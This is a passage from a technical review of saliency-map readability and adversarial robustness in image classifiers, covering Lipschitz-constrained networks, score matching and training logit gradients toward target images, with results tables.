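Serrurier and colleagues claim that constrained networks don't need SmoothGrad because their plain saliency maps are already nearly identical to the averaged ones. The CelebA results support this, with a distance between the two maps of 0.00031 for the constrained network and 0.14 for the ordinary one. On ImageNet, the distances were 3.7 × 10^−8 for the constrained network and 4.3 × 10^−8 for the ordinary ResNet-50. A distance this small doesn't show that averaging is unnecessary, since the ordinary ResNet-50 has one too and its maps are notoriously noisy. The distance probably reflects the size of the map values more than how the maps look.

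Two other results contradict the claim for ImageNet. An instability of 0.60 means the maps of nearby images have a rank correlation of only 0.40, so averaging them should make a visible difference. In the muFidelity test with random values, the constrained network's plain map scored 0.240 and its SmoothGrad map scored 0.001, which could not happen if the two maps were nearly identical.

The SmoothGrad score may be low because positive and negative values cancel when the test adds them up over a patch. The formula that Serrurier and colleagues give for the plain map takes absolute values, which prevents this, but their formula for SmoothGrad doesn't. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two maps scored almost the same on CelebA (0.244 and 0.248). Comparing the absolute values of both maps by rank correlation would be a fairer test.

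### The constraint or the loss?

The published comparisons change the constraint, the loss and several parts of the architecture at once. Serrurier and colleagues compare losses once, on Fashion-MNIST, where an older multiclass version of hKR reached 72.2 per cent accuracy and their new version reached 88.6 per cent. They report only accuracy for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the loss affects the gradients.

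The best evidence about the constraint without the hKR loss comes from *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020). They don't name the loss they used, but Serrurier and colleagues say it wasn't hKR. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different fifth of the data left out, and compared the networks' explanations of the same image. Explanations should be similar when two networks are both right and differ when only one is. A consistency score measures how well the distance between explanations separates these two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

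For the plain saliency map, consistency was 0.15 with ordinary networks and 0.81 with 1-Lipschitz networks of comparable accuracy. With SmoothGrad, the figures were 0.15 and 0.90, so SmoothGrad's averaging still helped the constrained networks in this experiment. But the constraint lowered consistency from 0.49 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM++, which builds its map from a late layer instead of the pixels.

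These differences are large, but the ordinary networks were ResNet-18s, whereas the constrained ones had only three convolutional layers, with average pooling and no residual connections. Shallow networks have steadier gradients even without constraints, and two small networks may resemble each other more than two large ones do. The consistency score measures only agreement between networks, so it doesn't show whether a person could recognize the object.

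A better experiment would be to train the same constrained architecture with hKR and with cross-entropy at several temperatures, then compare the gradients. The two-pixel example suggests that cross-entropy would give much of hKR's benefit at a low temperature but very little at a high one. If so, the benefit comes from combining a limited slope with a reward for large outputs, and the transport loss is one way to provide that reward.

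### Cost and accuracy

Serrurier and colleagues report that their networks take 3 to 6 times as long to train as ordinary ones, presumably in part because every training step has to orthogonalize the weights again. PGD-3 training takes 3.9 times as long as ordinary training and the gradient penalty about 2.5 times, so these networks are no faster to train than with PGD-3 and slower than with the gradient penalty. Prediction takes about as long as with an ordinary network, because the final orthogonal matrices can be computed once and stored.

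Lipschitz-constrained networks lose accuracy more from underfitting than from overfitting. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that they generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalizing from it. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) likewise find that the best methods tend to underfit, and that adding capacity under the constraint is harder than it looks. They had the most success with large, fully connected orthogonal layers at the end of the network.

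Recent work has focused on scale. *LipNeXt* (2026) says the main criticism of Lipschitz-based guarantees is their weak results on large datasets such as ImageNet, and introduces constrained networks with up to billions of parameters. These networks train about as fast as much smaller earlier designs. Their accuracy keeps improving with depth and width, although the scaling experiments used only 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

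More training data also improves certified accuracy, but slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these networks, reports that images generated by diffusion models have added up to 8 points. It also cites a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points.

This research aims at guaranteed robustness, so it leaves open whether larger constrained networks also have better gradients. The ImageNet results of Serrurier and colleagues weakly suggest that they do. Doubling the parameter count raised accuracy by 3 points and agreement with people from 0.54 to 0.57. By contrast, among the ordinary networks that Fel and colleagues tested, the most accurate ones tended to agree with people less.

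## Can gradients be trained directly to look like images?

A Lipschitz constraint limits a gradient's length but not its direction. Training can instead constrain the direction, by penalizing the network when its gradient points away from a target image. The gradients then come to resemble their targets, and the networks usually become harder to attack, even though they never train on attacked images. But a readable gradient is weaker evidence about a network that was trained to produce it. A readable logit gradient may be no evidence at all, because a network can be trained to make that gradient resemble any image without using the image to classify.

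### Hiding a picture in the logits

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes the logit gradients but not the predictions (see the first section). In the two-pixel model whose second pixel is useless, z_A = x_1 + 3·x_2 and z_B = 0, so the logit gradient of A is (1, 3), which gives most of the weight to the useless pixel. Adding g(x) = 9·x_1 − 3·x_2 to both logits changes the gradient of A to (10, 0), as if the network did not use the second pixel, and that of B to (9, −3).

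Adding g doesn't change the gradients of the probability or the loss, because with two classes they depend only on ∇z_A − ∇z_B, which stays (1, 3). At the image (1, 0), where p_A is 0.73 and the true class is A, the probability gradient stays (0.20, 0.59) and the loss gradient stays (−0.27, −0.81). Both gradients still show that the network depends on the useless pixel.

The added function can make the logit gradients look like any picture. Adding c·(r·x) to every logit adds c times the picture r to every logit gradient, and if c is large, only r is visible. Adding (c/2)·‖x‖² instead adds c·x, which for large c turns each saliency map into a copy of the input photograph. Such a network would have readable logit gradients but would be just as easy to attack as before. According to Srinivas and Fleuret, Heo and colleagues had already shown by experiment that retraining a model can change its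 explanations arbitrarily without hurting its performance.

### Score matching

Since logit gradients could look like anything, Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to know why they have any recognizable structure at all. From the definition of softmax,

∇z_i = ∇log p_i + ∇h, with h(x) = log Σ_j exp(z_j(x)).

The first term contains everything about the classification. The second is the same for every class, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't constrain it. They interpret exp(z_i) as proportional to the density that the network implicitly assigns to images of class i. The logit gradient is then the network's estimate of the score for that class, and they hypothesize that the gradient is readable when this estimate is close to the true score.

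To test this, they trained logit gradients towards the true score. Nobody knows the true score, but a method called score matching avoids the need for it. With a single pixel, let s be the model's slope and s* the true score. The average of ½(s − s*)² is the average of ½s² − s·s*, plus a constant. Because s* is p′/p, the average of s·s* is the integral of s·p′, which integration by parts turns into minus the average of s′. What remains to minimize is the average of

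½s² + s′,

which contains only the model's own slope and curvature. For Gaussian data with variance v and a model with s = −a·x, this average is ½a²v − a. It is lowest at a = 1/v, which gives the correct score, −x/v.

For images, the first term becomes half the squared length of the logit gradient, so score matching penalizes large gradients. The second becomes the sum of the logit's second derivatives over all pixels, and minimizing it favors logits that peak at the training images. Srinivas and Fleuret estimate this sum by adding a little noise to the image and measuring the average change in the logit, which needs one extra forward pass. Training collapses without a further constraint, because the logit can form an ever sharper peak at each training image. They therefore also penalize the sum when its magnitude is large.

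In one experiment, four ResNet-18s were trained on CIFAR-100, including one with a reversed objective that pushes the second derivatives up to a fixed limit. To measure how readable the gradients were, each network's logit gradients were followed from random inputs, and a separate network classified the resulting images.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Pictures classified as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
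| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Logit-gradient penalty | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9 | 16.4 |

The reversed network was more accurate than the score-matched one but had by far the worst gradients, so a network can be accurate without having readable gradients in practice as well as in theory. A plain penalty on the size of the logit gradient, which has no target, did better than score matching on both measures. Another setting of score matching reached 75.4 per cent accuracy and 85.6 per cent on the pictures. But results varied erratically between settings, with one tenfold change moving the picture score from 41 to 73 per cent, so it is unclear which method is better. None of the pictures looked realistic.

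Srinivas and Fleuret also tested the maps by setting the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measuring accuracy, which should stay high if those pixels are unimportant. The score-matched and penalized networks did best, but they might simply be more robust to missing pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used each of the four networks' gradients in turn to choose which pixels to hide from the ordinary network. The score-matched and penalized networks' gradients again did best, even compared with the ordinary network's own.

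This is good evidence that the gradients identify pixels with little information about the class. But it is odd evidence of faithfulness, because a map computed from one network can't reflect the peculiarities of another. The test seems to favor maps that mark what matters in the photograph, regardless of which network is used.

They measured accuracy because deletion tests often record the change in a logit, which depends on h as well as on the classification. A network could therefore score well or badly because of h, even though h never affects its decisions. They advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers at all, but recommend penalized or score-matched networks to anyone who must use them.

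### Targets from class images and diffusion models

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, were less interested in explanations than in cause and effect. Robust networks have readable gradients, and they wanted to find out whether networks with readable gradients are robust. They minimize

cross-entropy + λ·Σ_t [1 − cos(∇z_t(x), T_t(x))],

where T_t(x) is the target for class t at image x and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. For a gradient of (1, 3) and a target of (1, 0), the cosine is 0.32 and the penalty 0.68. Making the gradient ten times longer changes nothing, so any gain in robustness can't come from an explicit penalty on size.

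Three of the four kinds of target point from the image x towards a representative r_t of class t, so that T_t(x) = r_t − x. The representative is either an arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the image closest to x in a sample from the class.

These targets are crude. If a network's logit gradients equalled r_t − x everywhere, where r_t is the class average, its logits would be −½‖x − r_t‖² plus constants. It would classify photographs by their distance to ten blurry averages, so matching the targets conflicts with classifying well. The −x term is also irrelevant to the classification, since every class's target contains it. If the gradients match the targets in length as well as direction, this term cancels in the loss gradient, just as g did.

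The fourth kind of target comes from a diffusion model and doesn't have this defect. By Bayes' rule,

∇log p(t | x̃) = ∇log p(x̃ | t) − ∇log p(x̃),

where x̃ is a noisy copy of the image. A diffusion model trained with and without class labels estimates both scores on the right, and the difference between them is the target. It is proportional to the best guess at the clean image for someone who knows the class is t, minus the best guess for someone who doesn't know the class. Subtracting the second score removes whatever all classes share. With too little noise, both guesses are almost identical to the photograph and their difference is meaningless, while with too much noise they have little to do with the photograph. Ganz and colleagues chose a level in between.

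The table gives their results against AutoAttack. The Euclidean attacks have a radius of 0.5. The per-pixel attacks have a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on STL, a set of 96×96 photographs with only 5,000 training images. The adversarially trained networks used PGD-7.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean (%) | Robust, Euclidean (%) | Robust, per pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
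| | One image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| | Class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| | Diffusion score | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| | Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| | Adversarial, per pixel | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| | Diffusion score | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| | Adversarial, Euclidean | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |
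| | Adversarial, per pixel | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 82.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Diffusion score | 74.8 | 66.0 | 43.5 |
| | Adversarial, Euclidean | 55.0 | 46.0 | 23.3 |
| | Adversarial, per pixel | 54.9 | 46.3 | 28.3 |

All the targets made the networks much more robust. On the best-studied combination, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Euclidean adversarial training still beat the diffusion target by 8 points of clean accuracy and 5 points of robust accuracy against Euclidean attacks. The diffusion target was clearly better on STL. It was also clearly better with a vision transformer trained from scratch, except against per-pixel attacks, and it even raised the transformer's clean accuracy above that of ordinary training. In both cases data are scarce for the network, and the diffusion target brings in a second trained model that has learned what the classes look like. A fairer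 comparison would give adversarial training extra images generated by the same diffusion model.

Against Euclidean attacks of radius 1, the diffusion-trained ResNet-18 classified 30.4 per cent of images correctly, compared with 18.8 per cent for the network adversarially trained at radius 0.5. Ganz and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training at radius 1 would do better but would lose a lot of clean accuracy. Their own network also lost 15 points of clean accuracy.

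The gains were smaller on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion target reached 55.9 per cent clean accuracy and 29.3 per cent Euclidean robust accuracy, slightly below Euclidean adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached 57.4 and 25.2 per cent, compared with 61.2 and 2.4 per cent for ordinary training.

To assess readability, Ganz and colleagues examined how large targeted attacks changed test images, as Tsipras and colleagues had done. The attacks added recognizable features of the target class, and a larger λ made these features clearer and the model more robust. The vision transformer's images were better than those of its adversarially trained counterpart, but Ganz and colleagues did not measure readability quantitatively.

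Training was 2.13 times as fast as with PGD-7 and 6.14 times as fast as with PGD-20. These timings used batches of a single image, which leave most of a GPU idle, so the advantage may shrink at normal batch sizes. The loss requires a gradient for every class, so training on CIFAR-100 used ten random classes at each step to save computation. Training the diffusion model takes several more hours, but one diffusion model can be used for many classifiers.

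### Edges as the target

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a much simpler target on full-size ImageNet photographs: an edge map, computed by adding the squares of the photograph's horizontal and vertical derivatives. At each training step, they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network assigned higher probability, and used the cosine loss to align that class's logit gradient with the edge map. The method uses no attack, diffusion model or penalty on gradient size, though training took 128 epochs instead of the 100 they used for a gradient penalty.

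The resulting network had 76.8 per cent clean accuracy and 35.0 per cent robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255, about 60 per cent of the robustness of the adversarially trained network. Its logit gradient had a correlation of +0.606 with the edges, compared with +0.563 for the adversarially trained network.

But the target is the same for every class, so a network could match it by adding the same function of the image to every logit, which wouldn't change how it classifies. That would make the logit gradient look more like the target but leave the loss gradient unchanged. This seems to have happened to some extent. The loss gradient's correlation with edges was only +0.388 for the edge-trained network, compared with +0.569 for the adversarially trained network, where it was as strong as the logit gradient's.

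The robustness must come from a change in the classification. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. Another explanation is that pushing the logit gradients towards any shared picture might make a network more robust, because the loss gradient depends on the differences between logit gradients, and logit gradients that all point the same way can differ only in length. Training with the edge map of a different photograph would test whether the edges matter.

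Two variants failed. The first was meant to align the loss gradient with the edges, but its cosine loss had made no progress after 27 epochs. The second aligned the saliency map, which takes absolute values. It converged, but the network learned a shortcut in which the gradient's sign flips rapidly from pixel to pixel. The network's gradients resembled the image, but it wasn't robust. This directly shows that training for a readable map can succeed without improving anything else.

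### Copying the gradients of a robust network

The most obvious way to get interpretable gradients is to copy them from a network that already has them. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) trains a student network on unmodified images to match the loss gradients of an adversarially trained teacher. Adding the same function of the input to every logit doesn't change the loss gradient, so the student can't match the teacher that way.

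One part of their loss is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's gradients at the same image. The other comes from a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell the student's gradients from the teacher's while the student learns to make them harder to tell apart. The discriminator mattered more in an experiment on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy was 21.7 per cent with both parts, 16.0 without the squared difference and 3.9 without the discriminator.

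The teacher may come from a different task. Chan and colleagues took one teacher trained on handwritten digits and others trained on Tiny ImageNet, retrained only each teacher's last layer for CIFAR-10, and converted the images to fit. The table shows percentage accuracy against PGD attacks of radius 8/255 with different numbers of steps.

| Network | Clean | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
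|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, digit teacher | 93.6 | 63.6 | 56.9 | 43.5 | – |
| Student, Tiny ImageNet teacher, learned resizing | 93.2 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| Student, Tiny ImageNet teacher, plain resizing | 88.7 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| PGD-7 training | 87.3 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

The student with plain resizing nearly matches adversarial training and has slightly higher clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy levels off as the attacks get longer. The result with the digit teacher is harder to believe. With its last layer retrained for CIFAR-10, the digit network classifies 33 per cent of clean images correctly, and almost none after a 20-step attack. Its student's robust accuracy was still falling steeply at 20 steps. The student with learned resizing showed the same steep fall at that point and lost nearly half of its remaining robust accuracy under longer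 attacks, so the digit teacher's student would probably have lost much more too. All of these attacks follow the gradient, and training that reshapes the gradient may make it less useful to attackers without making the network robust.

An epoch took 347 seconds, compared with 815 for PGD-7 training. The 347 seconds exclude the adversarial training of the teacher, so the method saves computation only if the teacher is small, already exists or is used to train many students.

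Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, also take their targets from an adversarially trained network, but they clean them first. They average the teacher's logit gradient with SmoothGrad, then set values close to the mean to zero, which leaves only the most prominent parts. Their training loss is

cross-entropy − λ_d·cos(∇z_y, T) + λ_m·‖∇z_y‖,

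so it controls both the direction and the length of the true class's logit gradient.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Noack and colleagues report more robustness than from a penalty on the size of all the logit gradients, although their loss acts on only one of them. This suggests that a gradient's direction affects robustness, not only its size. Using SmoothGrad targets gave more robustness than using the teacher's plain gradients, especially against large attacks and types of attack that the teacher hadn't trained on. They take this as a sign that the student does more than copy a robust network. They don't offer the method as a practical defence, because it needs an adversarially trained network. Ganz and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, copying a teacher can't show whether readable gradients alone make a network robust.

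### Is the success circular?

If a network has readable gradients without being trained to have them, this suggests that it has learned what objects look like as a by-product of classifying them. If the training loss rewards gradients for resembling an image, a high resemblance score shows only that training worked. The clearest example is the edge-trained network, which had the highest correlation with edges.

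The large attacks that Ganz and colleagues used are a somewhat more independent test, because their loss acts only on gradients at the training images, while an attack follows gradients far from them. They were surprised that the pictures stayed meaningful there. However, an attack would also produce something like a horse if the gradient pointed from every image towards a typical horse.

Robustness is better evidence against the charge of circularity. It depends only on the predictions, so adding the same function to every logit cannot raise it, and neither the cosine loss nor the edge target includes it. The gains under AutoAttack therefore show that training changed how these networks classify. Most likely, they lost much of the unhelpful sensitivity to their inputs that ordinary training leaves in place.

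A network can lose those slopes and still have a misleading gradient. Yang and colleagues found on BlockMNIST that penalizing the logit gradient can make a network more robust but leave most of the leakage onto the irrelevant pattern. Training the gradient to match some targets would even encourage leakage. An edge map outlines the pattern as clearly as the digit, and the difference between a class average and the image is also nonzero on the pattern. Only the diffusion target should be blank there, because it leaves out whatever all classes share.

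Neither Ganz and colleagues nor Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their gradients, and the deletion tests of Srinivas and Fleuret mainly show which pixels are informative. BlockMNIST would be a good first test of faithfulness. The test should use the loss gradient or the difference between the two logit gradients, since a single logit gradient could pass or fail because of a picture that the network never uses.
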